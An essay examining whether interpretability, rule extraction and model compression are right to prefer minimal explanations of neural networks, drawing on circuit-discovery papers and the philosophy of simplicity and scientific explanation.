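# Minimality as an explanatory virtue in interpretability, rule extraction and model compression

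## The case for preferring the smallest sufficient mechanism

An explanation is minimal if removing any part of it would lose some of what it explains. People who study artificial neural networks tend to prefer explanations that are close to minimal, and when they have two accounts of a network's behaviour, they usually choose the one with fewer parts. This preference is strong in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by its internal workings. It is also found in two older practices, rule extraction, which restates a network as a list of readable rules, and model compression, which shrinks a network so that it needs less computation to run. It is less clear that the preference is justified, because a short account can be easy to read and still describe something the network does not do.

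### What is inside a network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. A photograph is represented by brightness values, and a sentence by a numerical code for each word or word fragment (a *token*). The computation runs in stages, called *layers*. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, called *weights*, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time over many examples to reduce the network's errors. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. The *activations* are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a given input, so they differ from input to input. A *neuron* is a single position in a layer and holds one activation. Nobody chooses the weights by hand, and nothing in a trained network is labelled with what it does.

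Most current language models are *transformers*, which are unusually easy to take apart. The network keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*, and two kinds of component in each layer add to it without overwriting it. *Attention heads* carry information from one position in the text to another, such as from a name early in a sentence to the place where it should appear again. *Multilayer perceptrons*, or MLPs, transform the information at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the stream as a sum in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. After ten layers, it holds the token's initial code plus ten terms from attention and ten from MLPs. Because the stream is a sum, one can examine what a single term contributed and rerun the network without it.

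That rerun is an *ablation*. The researcher replaces a component's output with something uninformative and observes what changes. Zero is the simplest replacement, but the component may never have output zero during training, so the network can fail because later layers receive an unfamiliar input rather than because the component mattered. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) gives this as the reason for using the component's output on another input instead. A third option is the component's average output over many inputs.

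*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) illustrates borrowing activations from another run with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19". A competent model completes it with two digits no lower than 73. The researcher runs the model on the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1973, stores the activations, and inserts some of them into a run on the original. A component that carried the constraint "73 or later" now carries no useful constraint, while the information about wars and years stays the same.

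Ablating one part of an otherwise intact network tests whether that part is *necessary*, while ablating everything else tests whether it is *sufficient*. Neither result implies the other, because a necessary part may be useless alone and a sufficient part may have a substitute elsewhere in the network.

### Four practices and what each makes small

Researchers doing *circuit discovery* represent a network's computation as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the flow of information between them. A *circuit* is a subgraph that they propose as responsible for one behaviour. Even small models have large graphs. Senthil Kumar counts 2,041 candidate edges in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and 43,993 in Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model from Alibaba. A common procedure starts from the whole graph and deletes nodes or edges one at a time, keeping each deletion if the remaining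 subgraph still behaves like the full model when everything else is ablated. In a much-studied example from 2023, Wang and colleagues describe a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that together pick the right name to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to".

*Dictionary learning* starts from the observation that single neurons are poor units of explanation, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A popular hypothesis is that the network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small additional network that approximates an activation as a weighted sum of a few entries, or *latents*, from a large learned dictionary. This is written h ≈ Dz, where h is the activation, D is the dictionary and z is a list of coefficients that are nearly all zero. Researchers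 keep the number of non-zero coefficients, called L0, small; Barez and colleagues report common settings between 32 and 150. The dictionary has several times as many entries as the activation has dimensions, so dictionary learning gives short descriptions of single inputs but needs a large vocabulary to do so.

*Rule extraction* produces a set of statements that a person can read, such as "refuse the loan if income is below this level and the applicant has missed a payment". The rules should give the same answers as the network, and *fidelity* is the share of inputs on which the two agree. Many methods use only the network's inputs and outputs, so their rules need not correspond to anything inside it. Other methods examine the network's internals. Barez and colleagues recall work from the 1990s in which Giles, Omlin and others took networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time, sorted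 their internal activations into distinct states, and modelled each network as a finite-state automaton, a machine with a list of states and transitions between them. Depending on the method, the aim is to minimise the number of rules, the number of conditions in each rule, or the number of states.

*Pruning* removes weights or whole units from a trained network while trying to preserve its accuracy, and size is measured by the number of non-zero weights. Engineers prune mainly to save memory and computing time, and the result is another network rather than a description of one. A pruned network should also keep all the abilities of the original, whereas a circuit only has to account for one behaviour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) use sparsity to help find circuits. They train language models at OpenAI with most weights constrained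 to be zero, leaving as few as about one in a thousand non-zero, so that each neuron has few connections to trace. They then look for circuits in these models.

### Smallness as a working assumption

Few of the people who follow these practices argue for smallness at any length. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) note the common convention of treating smaller circuits as more interpretable, cite seven earlier works that follow it, and design algorithms whose results provably meet various standards of minimality. Other papers define the task itself in terms of minimality. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes circuit discovery as identifying minimal subnetworks that implement a behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines it similarly and leaves human interpretation of the components to a separate, later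 phase. Under such a definition, a large circuit can only be read as a sign that the search is unfinished, even if the behaviour really does require a large part of the network.

Gao and colleagues are more guarded. They mainly measure interpretability by the average number of edges in a circuit, but they call circuit size "only a proxy". For three tasks, they also spent roughly a researcher's working day on each circuit, checking by hand that they could follow it.

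Senthil Kumar makes a good practical argument for small circuits, which is that they can be tested exhaustively. Proving that no part of a circuit is superfluous requires testing every subset of its edges. A computer can work through the 2¹³ = 8,192 subsets and 78 pairs of edges in a 13-edge circuit, but no computer can test all 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets of a 400-edge circuit. Wang and colleagues had already found exhaustive testing infeasible for their 26 heads, so they sampled subsets instead. This is a reason to want small circuits, but it gives no reason to expect that networks contain them.

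Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call a property of explanations an *explanatory virtue* if it reliably indicates truth, and an *explanatory value* if researchers merely prize it in practice. The convention that Hadad and colleagues record establishes that smallness is an explanatory value. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count simplicity among the virtues, but warn that different measures of it can rank the same explanations differently.

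### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Much also depends on what is being explained. With a network that predicts school grades, for example, the explanation could be about the network or about the pupils.

*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) follows a fictional researcher, Laura, who uses real data from Portuguese schools to study how language skills relate to mathematical skills. She starts with a straight-line formula, which predicts that a pupil with an average grade in Portuguese will get 10.46 out of 20 in mathematics and adds 0.77 for each extra point in Portuguese. Every number in the formula stands for something about pupils, so if the formula fits, Laura can learn about them by reading it. She then trains a three-layer neural network on all the attributes in the data, which lowers the mean squared error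 from 16.0 to 8.9, but no single weight in the network stands for anything about pupils.

She can now audit the network, to see whether it is sound or fair or how it arrives at its outputs, or she can use it to learn about pupils, for example by averaging its predictions over all pupils with a given Portuguese grade. She can do the latter without examining the network's internals, so it doesn't matter for that purpose whether they are compact. Freiesleben and colleagues insist on keeping the two goals separate, partly because an auditor distrusts the model, while a scientist has to trust it enough to learn from it. In philosophy of science, Lawler and Sullivan (2020), in *Model Explanation versus Model-Induced Explanation*, draw a related distinction for models in general, between explanations that a model provides and explanations that scientists reach by working with one.

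In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply the point to circuits and features. A mechanism found inside a model is at first only a source of hypotheses about the domain the model learned from, since the network may compute its answers quite differently from the process that generated the data. Those hypotheses need independent evidence. Suppose a network sorts X-ray images by a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves in the corner. The smallest mechanism that reproduces its diagnoses is a mark detector, which is a correct account of the network but explains nothing about the disease.

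A physicist's reasons for preferring simple theories may not apply to networks, because they concern what nature is like, whereas a network is produced by training that reduces its errors and does not generally require its workings to be compact. The case for minimality must therefore rest on claims about networks and the people who study them.

### Five premises

The argument below is a reconstruction. No single author makes it in this form, though researchers rely on each of its steps. In every premise, the thing to be explained is the model's behaviour.

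1. A small part of the model suffices for the behaviour.
2. The smallest sufficient part is unique, or nearly so.
3. The intact model uses that part when it produces the behaviour.
4. Smaller explanations are easier to understand.
5. Smaller explanations predict new cases better.

If all five are true, a researcher who finds the smallest sufficient part has found the real mechanism, in a readable form that will hold up on untested inputs. The five claims are easy to separate, though researchers often accept or doubt them together. Some existing tests already separate them. Shi and colleagues check whether a circuit preserves the model's performance, whether removing the circuit destroys the ability, and whether the circuit contains redundant edges. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) contains a checklist for claims to have found a minimal circuit, with separate entries for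 sufficiency, necessity, sparsity, robustness on held-out data and stability across random seeds.

**A small part suffices.** Shi and colleagues use the term "circuit hypothesis" for the claim that language models carry out their abilities through small subnetworks. The claim would be false of a behaviour to which a thousand components each contributed a thousandth, because the smallest sufficient part would be nearly the whole network. That part could still be unique, and the intact model would use it. Short explanations might still be clearer and more predictive where they exist, but this behaviour would not have one.

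**The smallest sufficient part may not be unique.** Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network in which several different parts are each sufficient. It takes two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and has six nodes, which compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and x₂⊕x₂. The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six nodes with ⊕, and equal terms cancel, so the output is always x₂. The node that computes x₂ is enough by itself. A node computing x₁ and a node computing x₁⊕x₂ are also enough together, because x₁⊕(x₁⊕x₂) = x₂, but neither is enough alone. In this network, the single node is the smallest sufficient circuit. But adding two more copies of it leaves the output unchanged, because the copies cancel, and three one-node circuits then tie for smallest, so we can't choose between them by size.

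There may also be no unique smallest mechanism because researchers can divide a network up in different ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) disputes the idea that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists describe mechanisms at the level of organs, cells and molecules without treating any level as the real one, and Williams and colleagues think the choice of level in a network likewise depends on what the researcher wants to do. The smallest sufficient set of attention heads and the smallest sufficient set of neurons may not be the same part of the network.

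The smallest sufficient mechanism can mislead a researcher if the intact model doesn't use it. Researchers show that a component is sufficient by disabling everything else, but they want to explain the network in its normal state. A component might contribute only when the others are disabled, much as an emergency generator powers a building only when the mains fail. The generator is simple to understand and may be the smallest thing that can keep the lights on. Someone who knew only about the generator would correctly predict that the lights will be on tomorrow, but on an ordinary day they run off the mains. Hu and colleagues draw a related distinction between information that an outside observer can read from a network's activations and information that later layers use.

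**Smaller is easier to understand.** This premise is about readers, and a circuit can satisfy the other four premises without satisfying it. A circuit with a single edge between two MLPs is tiny by edge count, though each MLP may contain thousands of neurons doing something nobody can describe. Senthil Kumar notes this limit in his own measure, which counts edges and ignores the computation inside the components they join. Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise the same worry about counting entities of any kind, since a count treats very complicated and very simple entities alike. They also hold that compression and comprehension are closely linked, because a good explanation shortens the data by exploiting its regularities. That is plausible only up to a point, since a compressed file is shorter than the text it encodes but nobody can read it.

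A smaller explanation does not necessarily predict better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish *accuracy*, the fit to data that the researcher already had, from *fruitfulness*, success on data that came later. Trimming an explanation until nothing more can be removed without loss guarantees only that it fits the cases used for trimming. Suppose a model can add numbers, and a researcher tests it only on sums in which no column adds up to more than nine. One small part of the network is sufficient for these sums, no other part is, the intact model uses that part, and it is easy to learn how it works. Trimming will still have discarded whatever the network uses to carry a one, because no test case required it. The explanation therefore predicts the wrong answer for 17 + 25, although it is accurate for every sum in the test set.

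## What is counted when simplicity is measured

All five premises depend on a way of measuring size, and the smallest part by one measure may not be the smallest by another. Sober (2002), in *What is the Problem of Simplicity?*, treats every kind of simplicity as minimising something, and thinks the hard part is deciding what to count. His example from psychology compares egoism, the theory that people ultimately want only their own benefit, with pluralism, which holds that they sometimes also want the benefit of others for its own sake. Egoism is simpler if we count types of ultimate desire, since it needs one and pluralism needs two. But to explain why people help each other, egoists have to assume that people also believe helping will benefit themselves. Pluralism doesn't need that belief, so it is simpler if we count beliefs about causes.

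### Few parts or little flexibility

In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) sort the many notions of simplicity in science into two groups. A model has *parsimony by components* if it has few meaningful parts, such as causes, rules or variables. A grammar with a few universal rules is simpler in this sense than one with separate rules for each language. A model has *parsimony by constraints* if it can fit only a few of the possible patterns of data. The hypothesis that a new drug has no effect fits only one kind of result, while the hypothesis that it has an effect of unspecified size and direction fits almost any result.

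Models with more parts can often fit more patterns. Adding a variable to a regression formula adds a part, and because the researcher can set its coefficient freely, the formula can also fit more patterns. But a theory can have many parts and still fit few patterns if the parts are not adjustable. Quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and charged particles, has many theoretical components, but its predictions are so precise that few possible measurements would agree with them. A formula with almost no parts can also fit any drawing. Dubova and colleagues cite a non-linear formula that can trace anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant by storing the drawing in the digits of its single parameter.

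Familiar ideas about simplicity can conflict. Sober compares the straight line y = a + bx with the parabola y = a + bx + cx². The line is simpler if we count adjustable parameters, since it has two and the parabola has three. But a line is a parabola with the extra assumption that c = 0, so the parabola is simpler if we count assumptions. In Dubova and colleagues' terms, the line is simpler by constraints because it assumes more.

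The meaning of flexibility is less obvious for an explanation of a network. A trained network with fixed weights has nothing left to adjust, and neither does a finished circuit, so each gives one output for each input, however many parts it has. Dubova and colleagues point out that researchers must decide whether to assess a whole class of models or one fitted model. With circuits, the flexibility is in the search. A researcher who may pick any 13 of the 2,041 candidate edges in GPT-2 small has about 2¹¹⁰ circuits to choose from, and one of them might match the model on a short list of test prompts by luck.

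### Entities, bits and programs

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare three measures of an explanation's simplicity. The first, *parsimony by components*, is the number of entities in the explanation. The second, *conciseness*, is its description length, the number of bits needed to write it down given a background theory. The third, *Kolmogorov complexity*, is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They regard the first as the weakest, and a method that relies on it earns only a middling mark for simplicity in their rubric.

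Counting bits and counting entities can give quite different results. In a code that treats all options alike, specifying one option out of N takes log₂N bits. Specifying which 13 of 2,041 edges belong to a circuit therefore takes about 110 bits, and specifying 26 takes about 197, so a circuit with twice as many edges has a description less than twice as long. The elephant formula has one parameter, but if that parameter needs a thousand binary digits, writing it down takes a thousand bits. Description length reveals this hidden flexibility, which is why Dubova and colleagues list it among the measures of parsimony by constraints.

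### Hard to vary

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adopt a criterion from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a good explanation is *hard to vary*. They express it with a score:

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E gives to the observed data, and k(E) is its complexity by some chosen measure. An explanation is hard to vary if its score is a local maximum, so that no small edit, such as inserting, deleting, replacing or transposing symbols, raises the score.

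Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate this with the seasons. In the Greek myth, winter comes because Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is away with Hades. The myth predicts that winter comes everywhere at once, which is false, since Australia's winter falls during the northern summer. A storyteller could also replace the gods with others without changing any prediction. In the modern explanation, the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year, and any change to the tilt or the orbit would change the predictions. Strictly, replacing one god with another of equal complexity leaves both terms of the score unchanged, so the formula excludes the myth only if every neighbouring explanation has to score lower.

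A short explanation can fail this test because adding to it may raise its score. Suppose an explanation takes 100 bits to write down and assigns probability 1/2 to each of 200 yes-or-no answers. Its score, the base-2 log probability of the answers minus the explanation's length in bits, is −200 − 100 = −300. If adding a 20-bit clause makes half of the answers certain, the score rises to −100 − 120 = −220. A long explanation can pass if every clause raises the log probability by more bits than it adds to the length.

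The test is also stricter than minimality, because minimality concerns only deletions. In the six-node network of Hadad and colleagues, the nodes computing x₁ and x₁⊕x₂ are sufficient together, but neither is sufficient alone, so the pair is minimal. However, deleting one and replacing the other with the node that computes x₂ leaves a single node that is sufficient. The pair therefore fails the test if explanations two edits away count as close.

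A weakness of the score is that accuracy and complexity need a common unit. If k is in bits and the logarithm is to base 2, both are measured in bits, and maximising the score minimises the total bits needed to write down the explanation and then the data with its help. If k is a number of edges, adding one edge lowers the score as much as halving the probability of the data, for no particular reason. Statisticians also disagree about how much weight to give complexity relative to accuracy. Two standard criteria for choosing between models both start from the log-likelihood of the best fit and subtract a penalty for each adjustable parameter. In Sober's formulation, the penalty is 1 under the Akaike criterion and log(n)/2 under the Bayesian criterion, where n is the number of data points. With a thousand data points, the Bayesian penalty is about 3.5 times as large.

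### What counts as one part

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Simplicity*, Alan Baker distinguishes the number of *kinds* of thing in a theory from the number of *individual* things. His example, in the entry's *Notes to Simplicity*, is a damaged lawn. If twelve rabbits did it, the explanation has one kind of animal and twelve individuals. If one deer and three rabbits did it, there are two kinds but only four individuals. Counting kinds has the further difficulty that the total depends on how we sort things into kinds.

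Wang and colleagues sort the 26 attention heads of their name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small into seven classes according to what they do. Each head has about 197,000 weights. The circuit has seven parts if we count classes, 26 if we count heads and about five million if we count weights, and another circuit might be smaller by one of these counts and larger by the others. *Simplicity as a Guide to Scientific Metaphysics* makes the general point that different ways of dividing a system into structural components suit different kinds of interaction. Someone who wants to switch off a behaviour by removing whole heads has a reason to count heads, but that reason does not apply to someone who wants to know how a head works.

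Reducing one count often increases another. Baker recalls that astronomers explained irregularities in the orbits of known planets by postulating another planet, Neptune, which added an object to the solar system but avoided complicating the laws of motion. Sparse autoencoders have a similar trade-off between L0 and dictionary size. Dubova and colleagues note that a model with many parameters, only a few of which are active on any given input, may be easier to interpret than a dense model with fewer parameters. Whether it is also smaller depends on whether we count all its parameters or only those active on one input.

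### The choice of language

Measuring in bits avoids the question of what counts as a part, but it requires choosing a language for the description. Sober shows why this choice matters with a puzzle from Nelson Goodman. Call something *grue* if it is green before 2050 and blue afterwards, and *bleen* if it is blue before 2050 and green afterwards. In English, "all emeralds are green" is shorter than "all emeralds are green until 2050 and blue afterwards". In a language whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen", the first claim becomes "all emeralds are grue until 2050 and bleen afterwards", and the second becomes "all emeralds are grue". Speakers who agree about every emerald can therefore disagree about which hypothesis is shorter. Probabilities don't have this problem, because logically equivalent sentences have the same probability.

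A network's activations can be described in terms of its neurons or the latents of a sparse autoencoder. An activation that takes hundreds of numbers to write in terms of neurons may take fifty in terms of latents, but the reader then also needs the autoencoder's dictionary. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) gives the rule that the length of a compressed file should include the instructions for decompressing it. Some researchers follow this rule by training sparse autoencoders to minimise description length instead of the number of active latents (L0).

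Kolmogorov complexity seems to offer a way out. Its definition allows any universal language, meaning one in which a programmer can write every possible program, and the *invariance theorem* limits how much the choice matters. Write K_U(s) for the length of the shortest program in language U that outputs the string s. For any two universal languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string s,

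|K_U(s) − K_V(s)| ≤ c

The constant depends on the two languages and not on s, because a program in V will also run in U if the programmer first adds an interpreter for V written in U. The interpreter adds the same length to every program. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts that Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each found the theorem independently in the 1960s.

An interpreter of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it can outweigh everything else for a short string. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to manipulate the result by changing an ordinary language so that one very short program has the same effect as a chosen long program. The new language is still universal, but the long program's output is now among the simplest strings. Kolmogorov expected estimates from reasonable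 languages to differ by hundreds of bits, rather than tens of thousands.

A constant of hundreds of bits is still too large for comparing circuits. In the code above, a 13-edge circuit and a 26-edge circuit differ by 87 bits. The theorem guarantees that two languages rank a pair of objects in the same order only if the objects' description lengths differ by more than 2c in one of the languages, so even a 50-bit constant would not guarantee the same order for these circuits. The theorem is more useful for a whole network, whose weights can fill hundreds of megabytes, than for a short explanation of it. Kolmogorov complexity is also difficult to use in practice because no algorithm can compute it for every string.

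Baker counts the theorem as a partial answer to the problem of language, which seems right, because researchers who compare short explanations still have to choose a language on other grounds. If they want people to understand the explanation, they should use terms those people know. To describe the network's mechanism, they need terms for the quantities its later layers use, and these may be two different languages.

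### A sign of truth or a convenience

Even if researchers agree on a measure of simplicity, they still need to explain why a lower score is a reason to believe an explanation. Sober (1998), in *Simplicity (in scientific theories)*, finds the practical and aesthetic appeal of simple theories obvious but their value as a guide to truth puzzling. Ockham's razor is the traditional rule against assuming more than necessary. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baker distinguishes a *methodological* version of the rule, under which it is reasonable to work with the simpler theory, from an *epistemic* version, under which it is reasonable to believe that theory.

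Philosophers have defended the epistemic version differently. Richard Swinburne holds that it is a basic principle, known without experience, that simplicity is evidence of truth. W. V. Quine thought that practical advantages are themselves rational grounds for choosing between theories. Sober rejects the search for a general defence and argues that simplicity supports a hypothesis only given background facts about the subject.

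Sober works through a case in which two students, Al and Beth, look out over a lake and both come to believe that there is a boat with a red sail on it. The simpler hypothesis is that they looked at the same object, and the alternative is that they looked at different ones. Let c be the chance that a given object is a red-sailed boat, p the chance that a student looking at one forms the belief, and q the chance that a student looking at something else does. (Sober allows p and q to differ between the students.) The probability that both form the belief is

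- cp² + (1 − c)q² if they looked at the same object
- (cp + (1 − c)q)² if they looked at different objects

The first exceeds the second by c(1 − c)(p − q)², which is positive unless p = q or c is 0 or 1. So the matching beliefs favour the simpler hypothesis, but only because of assumptions about how people see.

The matching beliefs may still not favour the simpler hypothesis enough. If there are r objects on the lake and each student picks one at random, the chance that they pick the same one is 1/r. The simpler hypothesis is then more probable only if it makes the matching beliefs more than r − 1 times as likely as its rival does. With c = 0.1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.01, it makes them about 8.3 times as likely, which is enough for five objects but not for twenty.

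Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, doubts that such reasoning covers every case. If two students hand in identical papers, collaboration is a simpler explanation than independent work, and it makes the match far more likely. But the hypothesis that they worked independently and happened to write the same words makes the match certain, so the match does not favour collaboration over this hypothesis, even though collaboration is still the simpler explanation. Lange accepts that collaboration remains more plausible because such a coincidence was very improbable beforehand, but points out that the match itself raises the probability of both hypotheses by the same factor.

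Lange instead looks at the record of past science. Scientists have often found that a striking similarity between different systems has a single explanation. Before Einstein, for example, physicists explained the current in a wire near a magnet differently depending on which of the two was moving, and Einstein gave one explanation for both cases. Each such discovery is some evidence that the next similarity will also have a common explanation, provided that the cases are alike. The record can also make a very simple hypothesis suspect, as it may in sociology and anthropology, where events tend to have many causes.

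On both Sober's and Lange's accounts, the value of a small circuit is an empirical matter. The relevant evidence would be how often the smallest sufficient circuit turned out to be the real one in networks whose mechanisms researchers know by independent means. Without such evidence, a circuit's small size is a good reason to study it first but only weak evidence that the network uses it.

### What each practice minimises

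Three of the four practices mainly count components. Pruning is harder to classify because a single weight in a trained network is seldom a meaningful component. Removing weights leaves fewer parameters to adjust in any further training, so pruning is closer to parsimony by constraints.

| Practice | Quantity minimised | Kind of simplicity | What the count omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit discovery | Nodes or edges in the circuit | Parsimony by components | The computation inside each node |
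| Dictionary learning | Latents active on one input (L0), or total bits in some versions | Parsimony by components for each input, or description length | With L0, the size of the dictionary |
| Rule extraction | Rules, conditions per rule, or states | Parsimony by components | How complicated the terms in the rules are |
| Pruning | Non-zero weights | Parsimony by constraints, if training continues | Whether the remaining weights mean anything to a reader |

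## What a good explanation may leave out

Researchers who agree on how to measure an explanation's size still need a rule for which parts they can drop. Philosophers of science have proposed several rules, mostly with physics and biology in mind, and a simple case shows how they differ. A grey stone breaks a window. It weighs 0.2 kilograms and hits the pane at 15 metres per second, so its momentum is 3 kg·m/s. Suppose the pane breaks whenever something hits it with a momentum of at least 1 kg·m/s. The gravity of a passing van also pulls very slightly on the stone.

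### Removing what the outcome does not need

Michael Strevens, in *Depth* (2008), proposes a rule much like the deletion procedure in circuit discovery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he starts with a set of true statements about the physical influences on an event, which together entail that it occurred. The derivation must follow the direction of causation, for example from a throw to the breakage it causes. Strevens then deletes every statement the derivation doesn't need and weakens the rest as far as he can while the conclusion still follows. The remaining factors are the *difference-makers*.

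In the window case, the explanation leaves out the van and the stone's colour. It replaces the stone's mass and speed with the statement that its momentum was at least 1 kg·m/s. Strevens keeps the fragility of the pane and the fact that nothing stopped the stone. But an explanation of why the window broke into exactly 31 pieces would probably need the exact speed, because it affects how the glass shatters.

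Much of this shortening comes from weakening statements rather than deleting them. The final explanation describes the same stone and pane as the first, but in less detail. Circuit discovery mostly deletes components, so it can leave a researcher with only a few of them but a lot of irrelevant detail about each.

A statement can be weakened too far to explain well. "A stone or a sonic boom hit the window" is weaker than "a stone hit the window", and the breakage can still follow from it, but it explains the breakage poorly. Strevens therefore requires *cohesion*, meaning that the different physical processes that would make a statement true must be close to one another in terms of fundamental physics. Stones and sonic booms are too different to meet this requirement. The review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the procedure as finding the best combination of generality,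 cohesion and accuracy, and Strevens calls the result an *explanatory kernel*.

Cohesion may be too strict for biology. Ecologists use the same pair of equations for the rise and fall of predator and prey populations, whether the animals are lions and zebras or spiders and flies. Because these animals differ so much physically, Strevens has to count the equations alone as a shallow explanation. Angela Potochnik objects that scientists who use the equations don't consider them shallow. Strevens can reply that ecologists take the workings of each species for granted and explain only what follows from them. He allows such explanations, but thinks that filling in the workings would deepen them. An explanation of a circuit that treats its attention heads as black boxes would have the same status.

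Strevens also uses difference-making to defend models that contain deliberate falsehoods. Some models used to explain Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, assume that gas molecules never collide. They do collide, but the collisions make no difference to whether the gas obeys the law. A reader who knows the assumption is false learns from it that collisions don't matter.

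### Fitting the cause to the effect

James Woodward starts from experiments instead of logical derivations. On his *interventionist* view, one thing causes another if some possible manipulation of the first would change the second without acting on it by any other route. An explanation should show how the outcome would have differed if its causes had been different. A man who takes birth control pills does not become pregnant, but the pills don't explain this, since he would not have become pregnant without them. For the same reason, Woodward would omit the stone's colour.

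This test alone allows too much detail. Slowing the stone to 4 metres per second would have saved the window, because its momentum would have been only 0.8, so its speed is a cause. But the window would still have broken if the stone had been slowed only to 14 metres per second. Woodward and Stephen Yablo therefore also want a cause to be *proportional* to its effect. Yablo's example is a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a scarlet triangle, the best explanation is that the triangle was red, because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red too. In Woodward's version, the description of a cause should include only the conditions under which the effect would have been different.

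Suppose a stone breaks a window pane that would break if anything hit it with a momentum of at least 1. "The stone had a momentum of 3" is too specific, because it leaves open whether a momentum of 2 would also have broken the pane. "Something touched the pane" is too vague, because a falling leaf could do that without breaking it. "Something hit the pane with a momentum of at least 1" is proportional. Proportionality can therefore require more detail as well as less, so an explanation can fail by being too short.

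Not everyone considers surplus detail a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry quotes Elliott Sober's 1999 argument that the worst one can say of an explanation with too much low-level detail is that it "explains too much". It also cites Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake, who object that Woodward's test always favours the lowest level, because a description of every atom in the stone would answer more questions about what might have happened. Woodward replies that once we know the stone's momentum, facts about its atoms make no further difference to whether the window breaks. That seems right if the question is only whether the window breaks, but the atoms could matter to someone asking where each crack would run.

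### Showing that details do not matter

Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, ask why very different systems behave alike. Magnets and fluids, for example, behave similarly near their critical points, where a magnet loses its magnetism and the difference between liquid and gas disappears. Physicists explain this with *renormalisation*, a mathematical technique that shows which small-scale details have no effect on large-scale behaviour. The number of dimensions and the symmetries of the system matter, but the kind of molecule does not. Physicists can therefore study a real fluid with an extremely simple model that shares few of its details. Batterman and Rice hold that such a model explains the fluid's behaviour because physicists can show that the remaining details are irrelevant, not because the model and the fluid share certain features.

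Their account suits the question of why panes of many kinds, hit by many kinds of object, all break suddenly once the blow is hard enough. It doesn't apply naturally to one broken window. An answer to the general question would leave out the composition of the glass and the shape of the object, but it would have to include an argument that these make no difference, so the complete explanation may be long even though the model is minimal.

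Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, points out an asymmetry that Batterman and Rice cannot account for. The simple model seems to explain the fluid and not vice versa, yet if the two belong to the same class, they belong to it equally. Lange also suspects that Batterman and Rice's account reduces to the one they reject. This worry is serious because once renormalisation has shown that dimension and symmetry are what matter, it is natural to say that the model explains by sharing them with the fluid. If so, Batterman and Rice have found a powerful way to identify irrelevant detail rather than a new kind of explanation.

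### Whether mechanists want every detail

*Mechanists* are philosophers who hold that we explain what a system does by describing its parts, their activities and their organisation. This definition does not require a list of every part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), a part belongs to a mechanism only if it is relevant to the phenomenon the mechanism produces.

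Critics accuse mechanists of believing that more detail is always better, partly because of how Carl Craver treats Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's famous model of the nerve impulse. The model includes channels that open and close in the cell membrane but does not specify the molecules that open and close them, and Craver considers it only a sketch of a mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies the charge because he accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have good practical reasons to omit details. The *Notes* add that it is hard to know what to make of an ideal that perhaps nobody should ever meet.

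Other mechanists think that leaving things out can make an explanation better in principle. In *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms*, Levy and Bechtel (2013) argue that when the pattern of connections explains a system's behaviour, scientists do well to ignore the specific parts and study the pattern with graph theory. In *Mechanistic Abstraction*, Boone and Piccinini (2016) argue that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation involves abstraction and doesn't need maximal detail.

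Abstraction of this kind is quite different from finding a small mechanism. Krickel, de Bruin and Douw, in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, recall work by Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz on epidemics. A disease can spread quickly even though most human contacts are within tight clusters, because a few long-range contacts greatly reduce the average number of steps between any two people. This explanation is short and mentions no individual, but it describes the contact network of a whole population. Nobody would discover it by removing people from the network until only the smallest group that could sustain an epidemic was left.

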